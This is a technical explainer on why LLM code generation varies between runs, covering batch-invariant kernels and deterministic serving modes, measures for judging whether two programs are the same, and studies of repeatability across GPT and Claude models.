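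Caching can make the first run of a prompt differ from later ones, because later runs may reuse intermediate results that the server stored during the first. Some systems store complete responses instead, which makes repeatability look perfect because the user receives a copy of an earlier program instead of a newly generated one.

Reasoning models add another source of variation, because every token of their reasoning becomes part of the context they use to write the program. At a nonzero temperature, the model samples this reasoning at random too. Users can reduce the reasoning on some models, for example by turning off the thinking that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does at the start of a response, but they cannot switch it off on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5, so a tester who gets two different programs from it cannot see where the runs diverged.

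Even when a model accepts temperature zero, long reasoning makes its responses less likely to match across runs. In *PerfArena*, GLM-5.3-Flash used 6,494 tokens, including its reasoning, per correct solution to LeetCode programming problems, while GPT-6 Astra used 321. If each token has an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of a flip, as in the earlier calculation, two responses of 6,494 tokens would match completely about 4% of the time, compared with 85% for 321 tokens. The programs would match more often than the full responses, since different reasoning can lead to the same code.

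### How batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the decoding rule, the weights and the software, but with standard kernels the output can still depend on how the server groups requests. Thinking Machines points out that this can also happen on processors other than GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels remove the dependence by adding the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. Only three operations in a typical language model need such kernels, because the others do not add up long lists of numbers.

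Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, so that the numbers stay in a manageable range. In its common form, RMSNorm, each entry $x_i$ of a list of length $d$ becomes

$$y_i = w_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

where $w_i$ is a learned weight. The order matters in the sum of squares. A batch-invariant kernel gives each token's whole list to one core. If the batch grows, each core works through more lists one after another, and the order within each list stays the same. If there are fewer lists than cores, the kernel can leave the spare cores idle instead of splitting the lists, which costs little because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

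For matrix multiplication, a batch-invariant kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it from start to finish. A 1,024 by 1,024 output with tiles of 128 by 128 has 64 tiles, so it can use only 64 cores, too few to keep a modern GPU busy. Standard libraries switch methods for such small outputs, but the batch-invariant kernel uses the same tile size and hardware instruction for every batch. In tests by Thinking Machines, it ran at about 80% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, and the slowdown was greatest for very small batches.

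Attention is harder because it also sums over earlier tokens, whose number grows as the model writes. The server may also process a prompt in one piece or several. Thinking Machines' software first places new tokens in the same store as the earlier ones, so the kernel always reads them in the same layout. It then splits the sum into pieces of fixed size, whereas a standard kernel sets the number of pieces by how many cores it needs to fill. With 1,000 stored tokens, a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 another. A kernel with a fixed size of 256 always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

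The server must then split long prompts into chunks only at those boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, and the server can process 8,192 tokens at once. By default, it takes all of the first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of the fixed piece size, here 2,048 tokens, so it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the other 144 for the next chunk.

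Even with these kernels, results can still differ between GPU types and software versions.

### What the deterministic modes cover and cost

Thinking Machines published a demonstration that replaces the standard kernels in vLLM, another open-source serving program, with batch-invariant ones. This setup produced the 1,000 identical texts about Feynman. SGLang's developers adopted several of these kernels and in September 2025 released a deterministic mode, which users of version 0.5.3 or later can switch on when they start the server.

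LMSYS tested deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B with three attention kernels: FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. Each test had 50 trials that varied in batch size, prompt mix or prompt length. In normal mode, the number of distinct outputs per test ranged from 1 to 18 and was highest for prompts that shared the first 2,048 tokens of a long text. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one distinct output. Two of the normal-mode tests did too, so a short test under favourable conditions can make an ordinary server look deterministic.

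The first release had several limits:

- It did not support mixture-of-experts models, although the Thinking Machines demonstration had already worked with one.
- It was deterministic on one or two GPUs, but splitting a model across more required further changes.
- Only FlashAttention 3 worked with the cache that reuses results for shared prompt beginnings.
- The speed tests used NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips, although the Triton version could also run on AMD hardware.

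Determinism makes generation slower. Thinking Machines requested 1,000 outputs of 90 to 110 tokens from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a second with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62% longer than standard vLLM. The company had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

LMSYS timed 256 requests at three lengths, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each for input and output. Deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer with FlashInfer, 27% to 36% longer with FlashAttention 3 and 45% to 55% longer with Triton. LMSYS compares its average slowdown of 34.35%, which covers only FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3, with the 61.5% it calculates for Thinking Machines. However, the two tests used different serving software and very different output lengths, so the gap is only a rough guide to which kernels are faster. LMSYS turned off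 the cache for shared prompt beginnings in all its speed tests, so a service that has to give up this cache for determinism would lose more speed than the figures show. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research.

*LLM-42*, a serving system described in 2026, generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels, verifies them by recomputing them with a fixed order of addition, and regenerates from any token that fails the check. MarginGate is similar but checks only steps with a small token margin. A server can limit verification to the requests that need repeatable output, while batch-invariant kernels slow down every request they process.

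### Whether determinism is desirable

*Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, argues that deterministic inference hides a model's range of behaviour. A tester who always sees the same output learns nothing about the others the model could produce, including rare failures. In the earlier example, `unique` has a probability of 12% at a temperature of 0.2. If programs that begin with `unique` contained a security flaw, a tester could run greedy decoding a thousand times and never see the flaw.

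This is a strong objection to judging a model by a single greedy output. It is much weaker against reproducible execution, because a system can sample many different outputs and still reproduce each of them. SGLang's deterministic mode supports this at nonzero temperatures by adding a noise term $g_i$ to each token's scaled logit and choosing the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right)$$

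If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly its softmax probability at temperature $T$. SGLang computes the noise from the request's seed, so the same prompt and seed always give the same token. A tester who used 100 seeds in the example would expect `unique` about 12 times, and could reproduce any faulty program by reusing its seed.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many varied attempts and learns from their scores. Experiments have already combined random sampling, which supplies the variety, with deterministic arithmetic, which makes the results reproducible. LMSYS reports that two independent training runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves even though both sampled at a nonzero temperature. Thinking Machines found that training could collapse when the system generating the attempts and the system learning from them computed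 slightly different numbers, but ran smoothly when the numbers matched exactly.

The table compares what common setups guarantee when someone repeats an identical prompt. None of them guarantees the same program for a reworded prompt.

| Setup | Random draw | Other requests can change the output | Guarantee for an identical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, default settings | Usually | Usually | None |
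| Hosted model that accepts temperature zero | No | Usually | Greedy or near-greedy selection, but not the same text |
| Self-run model, greedy decoding, standard kernels | No | Yes | Same text if the hardware, software, grouping of requests and cached results stay the same |
| Self-run model, greedy decoding, batch-invariant kernels | No | No | Same text under any traffic, if the hardware and software stay the same and the deterministic mode supports the model |

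## Deciding whether two programs are the same

Any test of repeatability or paraphrase robustness needs a rule for when two programs count as the same. The strictest rule requires identical bytes, and the loosest requires only the same test result. Suppose a model answers the request "remove duplicates from a list" with the one-line program from the opening example, a loop like the two there, and a third version that sorts its result:

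```python
def dedupe(xs):                      # A
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

def dedupe(xs):                      # B
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out

def dedupe(xs):                      # C
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

All three return `[1, 2]` for the list `[1, 2, 2]`. For `[3, 1, 3]`, A and B return `[3, 1]`, but C returns `[1, 3]`. For `[[1], [1]]`, B returns `[[1]]`. A stops with an error, as before, and so does C, because a set cannot contain a list either.

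### Identical text and identical trees

Exact matching compares two files byte by byte. It works for any programming language and needs no parser, but it also counts differences that hardly anyone cares about, such as a trailing space, a Windows line ending or a comment after the last line of one program.

Normalisation removes differences in layout and comments before the comparison. In Python, `ast.unparse(ast.parse(code))` parses a program and prints it again in a standard layout, without comments or blank lines. Simpler methods can damage the program. Deleting everything after a `#` breaks any string that contains that character, and stripping all whitespace removes the indentation that shows where a loop ends. Normalised programs still differ if one calls its argument `xs` and the other calls it `items`.

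To ignore differences in variable names, a tester can parse each program into a syntax tree, replace the local names with `v1`, `v2` and so on in order of appearance, and check whether the trees are equal. The names of built-in functions must stay unchanged, or `list(set(xs))` and `sorted(set(xs))` would produce identical trees. Small rewrites still cause a mismatch. For example, `x not in out` and `not x in out` mean the same thing but have different trees.

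A, B and C differ from one another under all three rules. Unlike these yes-or-no rules, edit distance and syntax-tree similarity measure how much two programs differ.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Ouyang and colleagues split each program at whitespace and compute the edit distance between the resulting sequences of pieces. A has four pieces (`def`, `dedupe(xs):`, `return` and `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`), and so does C. A and C differ only in the last piece, so their distance is 1. B has 17 pieces and is at distance 14 from both A and C.

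Long programs tend to have larger distances, so testers often convert the distance $d$ to a similarity by dividing by the size of the larger program. *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) uses this normalisation for text, tokens, trees and graphs:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

A and C score 0.75 while A and B score 0.18, even though A and B both keep the original order and C does not. The score also depends on how the tester splits the text. Under Ouyang and colleagues' rule, a space after an opening bracket would add a piece, but a tokeniser built for Python would ignore the space.

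Ouyang and colleagues also measure the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of pieces that two programs share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They divide its length by the length of the reference program. A and B share three pieces, so they score 0.75 with A as the reference and 0.18 with B. Repeated runs have no natural reference, so a tester should average the scores from both directions.

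Winnowing, another text measure, hashes every run of $k$ consecutive tokens in two programs, keeps the smallest hash in each sliding window as a fingerprint, and reports the share of fingerprints the programs have in common. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) applied it to programs that GPT-4o had generated at a temperature of 0.7. Similarity scores for the same programs fell as $k$ rose from 2 to 5 to 10, so a winnowing score is hard to interpret without its settings.

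### Syntax-tree similarity

Tree Similarity of Edit Distance (TSED) applies the same idea to syntax trees. Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, parse both programs with a tool called tree-sitter. An algorithm called APTED then finds the cheapest series of node insertions, deletions and renamings that turns one tree into the other. If $\delta$ is the total cost and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the trees, then

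$$\text{TSED} = \max\left\{1 - \frac{\delta}{\text{MaxNodes}(G_1, G_2)},\; 0\right\}$$

where MaxNodes is the number of nodes in the larger tree. The floor at zero matters for trees of very different shapes, such as a deep chain and a flat row, because turning one into the other can take more edits than the larger tree has nodes. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a collection of Python classes, uses the formula without the floor, so its scores could in principle be negative.

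Simplified trees for the bodies of A and C look like this, with each node's children in brackets:

```
A: body(return(call(list, call(attribute(dict, fromkeys), xs))))
C: body(return(call(sorted, call(set, xs))))
```

A has nine nodes and C has seven. Turning A into C takes four edits: renaming `list` to `sorted`, renaming `attribute` to `set`, and deleting `dict` and `fromkeys`. If each edit counts as 1, the TSED is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. B has 18 nodes, and turning A into B takes nine insertions and six renamings, for a TSED of 0.17. A real parser creates more nodes and would give somewhat different values.

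The score also depends on what the nodes record. If the trees recorded only that a node is a name, and not which name, A and C would score 0.78 and A and B 0.39. Some measures discard names on purpose. CodeBLEU, a widely used measure of code similarity, combines overlapping words with a comparison of syntax trees and data flow. As *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes the tree comparison, it removes all leaf nodes, which hold the names, and calculates how many of the reference's subtrees also appear in the candidate:

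$$\text{ASTSim} = \frac{\text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(T_{\text{cand}})}{\text{Count}(T_{\text{ref}})}$$

Without leaves, `list(set(xs))` and `sorted(set(xs))` look the same.

Edit costs are another setting. Song and colleagues tried different costs on Java programs and found that 0.8 for an insertion and 1 for the other edits made TSED agree best with similarity scores from GPT-4. This is a weak standard, because GPT-4's scores changed by about 0.19 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it scored the same pairs again. Unequal costs also make the result depend on the order of the programs, a problem that equal costs avoid. With insertions at 0.8, the simplified trees give 0.27 for turning A into B and 0.17 for turning B into A.

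Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy*, count small subtrees instead of edits. They list every node together with its immediate children and compare how often each pattern occurs in the two programs. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two frequency distributions and $M$ is their average, the similarity is

$$S = 1 - \left( H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(P) + H(Q)\right] \right)$$

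where $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The method is fast, but it can miss a change in the order of statements. Sorting a list and then keeping its first three items gives a different result from keeping the first three and then sorting them. The two versions contain the same patterns equally often, so they score 1.

Different measures can disagree about which model is more consistent. Song, Sun and colleagues sent each prompt five times to models released in 2024, at a temperature they do not report. On Python tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B looked more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences (0.61 against 0.43), but slightly less consistent on TSED (0.76 against 0.79).

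Structural measures can give very different scores for the same comparison. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with benign ones. Whole-tree edit similarity averaged 0.27, while Jaccard similarity, which ignores hierarchy and order, averaged 0.94. A threshold for counting programs as the same, such as 0.8, therefore cannot be carried over from one measure to another.

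### Why general text measures discriminate poorly

BLEU and BERT score were designed for ordinary language. BERT score uses a language model to convert each text into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. Paleyes and colleagues used it to compare programs that models had generated at temperature zero from original and altered prompts. The average score was 98.0%, and all 26,532 comparisons scored above 91.0%. On one example task, BERT scores stayed between 96% and 100%, while TSED scores covered most of their possible range. They found that BLEU performed even worse than BERT score. A tester could rescale BERT scores to spread them out, but this would also magnify any noise.

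Small edits make it especially hard to decide whether two programs are the same. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) point out in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* that changing `<` to `<=` can reverse the result of every test while barely changing the program's numerical representation.

Measures designed for code have a similar weakness. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested CodeBLEU and three other metrics on pairs of programs in which both programs behaved the same. The scores were still higher when the programs looked more alike. They found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in an evaluation.

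Dristi and Dwyer give an example of two palindrome checkers that differ only in `==` and `!=`. The two look 99% alike, but their behavioural similarity is scored at 0.00. A third checker, which compares the text with its reverse, looks only 48% like the correct loop but behaves identically. Any behavioural score depends on the inputs as well as the programs. The 0.00 cannot hold for every set of inputs, because both loops return `False` for "abc", the faulty one because the middle letter equals itself.

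### Output equivalence and test verdicts

To measure output equivalence, a tester runs the programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Ouyang and colleagues use each benchmark's own test inputs and calculate an output equivalence rate (OER) for each task:

$$\text{OER} = \frac{\text{number of tests on which all programs give the same output}}{\text{number of tests}}$$

They also calculate the rate for each pair of programs and average the results. Two programs that raise exceptions or time out (after 3 seconds) count as agreeing if their error messages are the same. On the three inputs from the start of this section, all three programs agree only on `[1, 2, 2]`, so the OER is 1/3. A and B agree on two inputs. A and C also agree on two, because both fail on `[[1], [1]]` with the same message in Python 3.13 and earlier.

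A second rate, OER (no ex.), gives no credit when programs raise matching errors on a test. Those tests evidently still count in the total, so even identical programs can score below 1. In one experiment with GPT-3.5, a model from before 2025, at temperature zero, the candidates had identical text and an OER of 1.00, but an OER (no ex.) of only 0.81.

Other researchers treat errors differently. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), a tool for comparing program behaviour, counts any two failures as agreement, whatever the messages. *HyClone* (2025), a method for finding programs that do the same job, discards an input if it causes a runtime error in the program it was generated for. The table shows how much the rule matters for the three inputs.

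| Treatment of errors | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match if the messages match | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Match whenever both programs fail | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Never match | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Drop any input on which a program fails | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A timeout can also make two equivalent programs look different. For a list of 100,000 different numbers, A looks up each number once, while B checks each number against all the earlier ones, which takes about 5 billion comparisons. A would finish within 3 seconds and B would not, so the tester would record a difference in output even though B would eventually return the same list.

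The loosest measure compares only whether each program passes a test suite. If the suite's only input is `[1, 2, 2]`, all three programs pass. If it also requires `[3, 1]` for the input `[3, 1, 3]`, C fails. The request didn't specify an order, so whether C passes depends on how the test writer interpreted the request. Two programs can also get the same verdict by failing for unrelated reasons. HumanEval averages 9.24 tests per problem, while CodeContests, a set of competition problems, averages 203.84, so a matching verdict on HumanEval is usually weaker evidence that two programs behave the same way.

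| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | No | No | No |
| Identical text after normalisation | No | No | No |
| Identical tree after renaming variables | No | No | No |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TSED, simplified trees | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| OER on three inputs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Same verdict, order tested | Yes | No | No |
| Same verdict, order not tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |

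The yes-or-no measures form a sequence from strictest to loosest. Programs with identical text have identical trees, programs with identical trees almost always behave the same, and programs that behave the same get the same verdict. The similarity scores don't fit into this sequence. Edit distance and TSED both rate A closer to C than to B, although only C changes the order of the list.

### Evidence from generated inputs

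No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same. To see why, take any program P and put it in front of A's only step:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    run(P)
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))
```

For any program P and any function A that always finishes, one can write a second function that runs P and then returns A's result. Ignoring anything P prints or changes, the second function is equivalent to A exactly when P eventually stops. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Many individual pairs can still be proved equivalent, but Dristi and Dwyer note that formal methods do not scale.

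Differential testing looks for differences instead. The tester runs both programs on the same input and records any mismatch, so nobody has to know the correct answer. Fuzzing automates the supply of inputs by making many random changes to a few starting examples. A single mismatch proves that the programs differ. If they disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs that a generator produces, the chance that $m$ independent inputs all miss the difference is, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe show,

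$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - \delta)^m$$

If two programs differ on a fraction $\delta$ = 1% of inputs, a test with 100 random inputs misses the difference 37% of the time, and a test with 1,000 misses it about once in 23,000 tries. If the programs agree on all 1,000 inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that they differ on less than 0.3% of inputs from the same generator.

The choice of input generator matters more than the number of inputs. On lists of three different numbers in random order, A and C agree only when the numbers are in ascending order, which happens one time in six. Ten such lists would almost certainly reveal the difference, but a million already sorted lists would not. A generator that only makes lists of numbers will never distinguish A from B. Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that most real defects affect a sizable share of inputs, but they ask a language model to write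 the inputs, which may not be independent or typical of real use.

DIFUZZI has a language model write a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. It tests the generator on 100 sequences of bytes and returns any errors to the model for repair, with at most three attempts in total. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that reach new parts of either program being compared, and stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds by default. The similarity score is the share of inputs on which both programs give the same output or both fail.

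Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, judging equivalence by the benchmarks' own test suites. It detected every non-equivalent pair that differed by a single deliberate edit, and 92% of those with separately written programs, which are the closer comparison for repeated runs. The best of three language models that judged the programs without running them detected 82%.

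DIFUZZI accepts an input as valid if the first program, the reference, finishes normally on it. The input `[[1], [1]]` is valid and reveals a difference between A and B when B is the reference, but counts as an error in the generator when A is. Someone comparing two runs of a prompt has no reason to prefer either program as the reference, so it makes sense to run DIFUZZI once with each. DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a change to a file or a global variable.

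When two programs agree on every input tried so far, a tester can search for an input that makes them produce different outputs. *BACE* (2026), a system that develops programs and tests together, gives a language model both programs and the tests they pass, and the model writes a script to generate inputs on which the programs might differ.

### Preparing programs for a fair comparison

Before comparing programs, the tester has to extract each one from the model's response, which often includes an explanation. Ouyang and colleagues asked for the code in Markdown, a text format that marks where a block of code begins and ends, because plain responses didn't mark this clearly. A response may still have several blocks, such as a function followed by an example of its use. Joining them could add printed output to the program, and taking only the last could discard the function. The tester should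 apply the same extraction rule to every response and keep the original responses to check whether an apparent difference between programs is an extraction error. If the testing software calls a function by name, every prompt should specify that name, or a correct function will fail when the model names it something else, such as `remove_duplicates`.

The language and library versions must also stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues installed the necessary libraries in advance so that a missing one would not look like a fault in the program. Even error messages can change between versions. Python 3.14 introduced separate messages for using a list as a dictionary key and using one as a set element, so A and C no longer fail with the same message on `[[1], [1]]`. Their OER on the three inputs falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although neither program has changed.

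Some programs give different outputs when run again on the same input. A fourth answer, `list(set(xs))`, can return the same strings in a different order each time Python starts, because Python randomises how it stores strings in a set. Running every program twice on each input before comparing it with others reveals many such cases. Setting the `PYTHONHASHSEED` environment variable to a fixed number makes this order repeatable. If the task allows any order, the tester can ignore order when comparing outputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe avoid the problem by assuming that programs are deterministic and that each input has only one correct output.

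Programs that use the current date need a fixed clock, and those that use random numbers need a fixed seed. Even with the same seed, two correct ways of shuffling a list may use the random numbers differently and return different orders. In that case, the tester can check that each result contains the right items and compare how often each order occurs over many runs.

### Whether only behaviour matters

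Someone who runs a program without reading it might reasonably argue that only behaviour matters. On this view, the low TSED between A and B is misleading, and a model that alternates between them is consistent enough. Text measures do exaggerate the differences caused by renaming and reformatting, and structural measures exaggerate those caused by harmless rewrites.

But a team that maintains the code has to review it again whenever its structure changes, even if it still does the same job. Structural differences can also point to behaviour that the tests did not cover. A and B give the same output for every list of whole numbers, but one is much slower on long lists and the other fails on nested ones. Paleyes and colleagues recommend combining structural measures with functional tests to separate harmless variety from real instability.

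A behavioural score also cannot replace a structural one. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compares repeated attempts by coding agents using Claude models, with the temperature fixed at its default of 1. The number of files and lines varied independently of the functional score in both model generations it covers. Output equivalence over a wide range of inputs is enough for a service whose users only run the code, but a team that maintains the code also needs a structural measure.

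## Repeated runs of an identical prompt

The first systematic study of repeated code generation dates from 2023, and the models it covers are now outdated. Ouyang and colleagues used 829 programming problems: the 165 in the CodeContests test set, all 164 in HumanEval, and 500 drawn at random from APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites. They asked GPT-3.5 to solve each problem in Python in five separate requests and compared the five programs. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

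### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Their main measure is the share of tasks with an output equivalence rate of zero, meaning that on every test, at least two of the five programs gave different outputs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rate of zero at temperature 1 | Rate of zero at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

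Across all three benchmarks, 458 of the 829 tasks had no common output at temperature 1, the default. Setting the temperature to zero roughly halved that number to 239, which is still more than a quarter of the tasks.

Most of the programs for a task can behave identically even when the rate is zero, so Ouyang and colleagues go too far in interpreting that rate as "completely different semantics". If four of the five programs are identical and the fifth crashes on every test, the rate is zero, but six of the ten pairs agree completely. At temperature 1, pairs of programs for HumanEval gave the same output on 67% of tests on average, although nearly half of the tasks had a rate of zero.

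The effect on correctness was still large. On 65 of the 164 HumanEval tasks at temperature 1, one program passed every test while another passed none. This happened on only 3.64% of CodeContests tasks, but mainly because GPT-3.5 did poorly on them. Its programs passed 16% of the tests on average, and when all five programs for a task fail, there is no difference in correctness to measure.

The paper gives the most detail for GPT-3.5 on CodeContests:

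| Measure, averaged over tasks | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests on which all five programs agree | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Share of tests on which two programs agree | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Longest common subsequence, as a share of the reference | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Edit distance, in pieces | 23.45 | 44.48 | 58.80 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

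Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero quadrupled the agreement among all five programs and hardly changed how many tests they passed.

At temperature zero, GPT-4 was no more repeatable than GPT-3.5. For both models, all five programs agreed on 37% of CodeContests tests. GPT-4's programs agreed on none of the tests for 41.21% of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call GPT-4 slightly more deterministic at temperature 1, but their table shows a wide gap, with GPT-4's programs agreeing on none of the tests for 46.06% of tasks, compared with 75.76% for GPT-3.5.

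GPT-4's average edit distance was also almost the same at both temperatures, at 24.54 for temperature 1 and 24.45 for temperature zero. Random sampling should add some variation, so either GPT-4's top token had nearly all the probability at most steps, or the temperature setting had no effect. The paper doesn't discuss this, so the comparison between models at temperature zero is safer than the comparison between temperatures.

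### What made the programs vary more

OpenAI's interface also let users ask for several answers in one request. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for five programs this way at temperature zero, all five had identical text, while programs from five separate requests shared only about 61% of their pieces. The variation therefore arose between requests, as the batching explanation predicts, because the server could compute all five answers to one request under the same conditions. The service might also have computed one answer and returned five copies. Either way, a tester who collects repeated runs in one request will overestimate repeatability. At temperature 1, the two methods gave about the same agreement.

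The instruction given with the problem also mattered. Using GPT-3.5 on CodeContests at temperature zero, Ouyang and colleagues compared their basic prompt with one that asked for code "as concise as possible" and one that asked the model to write out its reasoning steps before the code (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Prompt | Tests on which all five agree | Longest common subsequence | Tests passed |
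|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Basic | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The chain-of-thought prompt produced the most correct programs but the least repeatable ones, probably because the written reasoning adds tokens that can differ between runs before the code begins, though the study didn't test this. At temperature 1, the three prompts gave almost equal agreement (0.10, 0.09 and 0.10), presumably because random sampling outweighed any effect of the prompt.

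Programs for the same task tended to be less similar when its description was longer, both at temperature 1 and at temperature zero. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a long description may be harder for the model to understand. In their example, the five programs for a problem about updating two arrays, described in 2,149 characters, had an average edit distance of 111.5 and never all agreed on a test. The programs for a problem about telephone poles, described in 1,511 characters, had an average edit distance of 3.5 and all passed every test.

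But the array problem also requires four kinds of operation on ranges of numbers, including sums of Fibonacci numbers, so it may need a longer and harder program. Even the "short" description is more than three times as long as the HumanEval average of 451 characters. Ouyang and colleagues say they draw no causal conclusions from these correlations. A causal test would have to lengthen a single task's description without changing the task.

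Few researchers at the time accounted for this variation between runs. Of the 76 experimental papers in the literature review, from January 2022 to July 2023, 49 didn't mention the problem and another 11 discussed it but did nothing to address it. The remaining 16 (21.1%) fixed random seeds, repeated their experiments or reported the spread of their results.

### A replication with contradictory figures

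Sawadogo, Sabane and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Non-Determinism of Code Generation by the GPT-3.5 Large Language Model* (2025) that a different prompt removed most of the variation. They used the same three benchmarks and again sent five requests per problem. Their prompt told the model to analyse the task, plan the steps and then write the code. They call this Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and picks the best. However, the three-step prompt they print is much closer to the chain-of-thought prompt that made GPT-3.5 less repeatable in the original study.

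Sawadogo and colleagues report that the share of tasks with no identical test outputs fell from 72.73% in the original study to 4.32% on CodeContests and from 60.40% to 9% on APPS, while on HumanEval it was 69%, compared with 65.85%. The original study's figures evidently come from an early version of that paper. The comparison is unsound because it mixes two measures. Sawadogo and colleagues' table lists the new figures under test pass rate, where they should be the share of tasks on which one program passed every test and another passed none. For output equivalence, the measure in the original study, the table lists 0% for all three benchmarks.

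Taken literally, that would be near-perfect repeatability at temperature 1, the setting for their main results. The other figures make this hard to believe:

- The maximum difference in pass rate is 0.00 on every benchmark, yet the variance of the pass rates is above zero. If five numbers don't differ, their variance must be zero.
- For APPS at temperature 1, the share of tasks with the largest possible difference in pass rate is 9% in one table and 0.43 in another.
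- At temperature 2, the average edit distance is zero, which means identical text, but the longest common subsequence is 0.05, which means almost nothing in common.

The last pair of figures could arise if most of the extracted programs were empty, because two empty files are identical and also share no code. The paper does not explain them. Its only results at temperature zero are for APPS, where it reports an edit distance of zero and an output equivalence of 1.00. It also concludes that temperature zero does not completely remove the variation. These results neither confirm nor refute the original study. They also can't show that the new prompt helps, because Sawadogo and colleagues changed the prompt and raised the time limit for each test from 3 to 9 seconds without running the original prompt for comparison.

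### Newer models at temperature zero

Jacopin's April 2026 study of test placement has the most useful repeated-run data for recent models. It examines whether models keep the tests that a prompt supplies, and it also measures repeatability. In the simplest experiment, the heap task described earlier, the models wrote their own tests, and every program passed.

| Model | Runs | Repeatability score |
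|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 50 each | 100% |
| RNJ-1, a small model from Essential AI | 50 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (from before 2025) | 50 | 94% |
| Devstral-2512, a coding model from Mistral | 50 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 30% |
| Mistral Medium | 50 | 0% |

The score is the percentage of identical outputs, but Jacopin does not define it precisely enough for others to recalculate it. It can't be the share of runs that returned the most common program, because 50 different programs from 50 runs would then score 2%.

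Opus 4.6 was the least repeatable Claude model, producing 6 to 11 distinct programs per experiment. In one experiment, the prompt supplied 28 tests written in Rust, and ten runs produced six different programs. All six compiled, kept the tests and passed them. Jacopin describes the differences as "purely cosmetic", limited to variable names, comments and code organisation.

A second set of experiments shows how much repeatability can depend on the prompt. Jacopin again asked for the heap in Python, but now supplied the tests either inside each function's description, at the end of the file, or in a separate file. The table gives the number of distinct programs in 50 runs at temperature zero.

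| Model | Tests in descriptions | Tests at end of file | Tests in separate file |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNJ-1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 9 |

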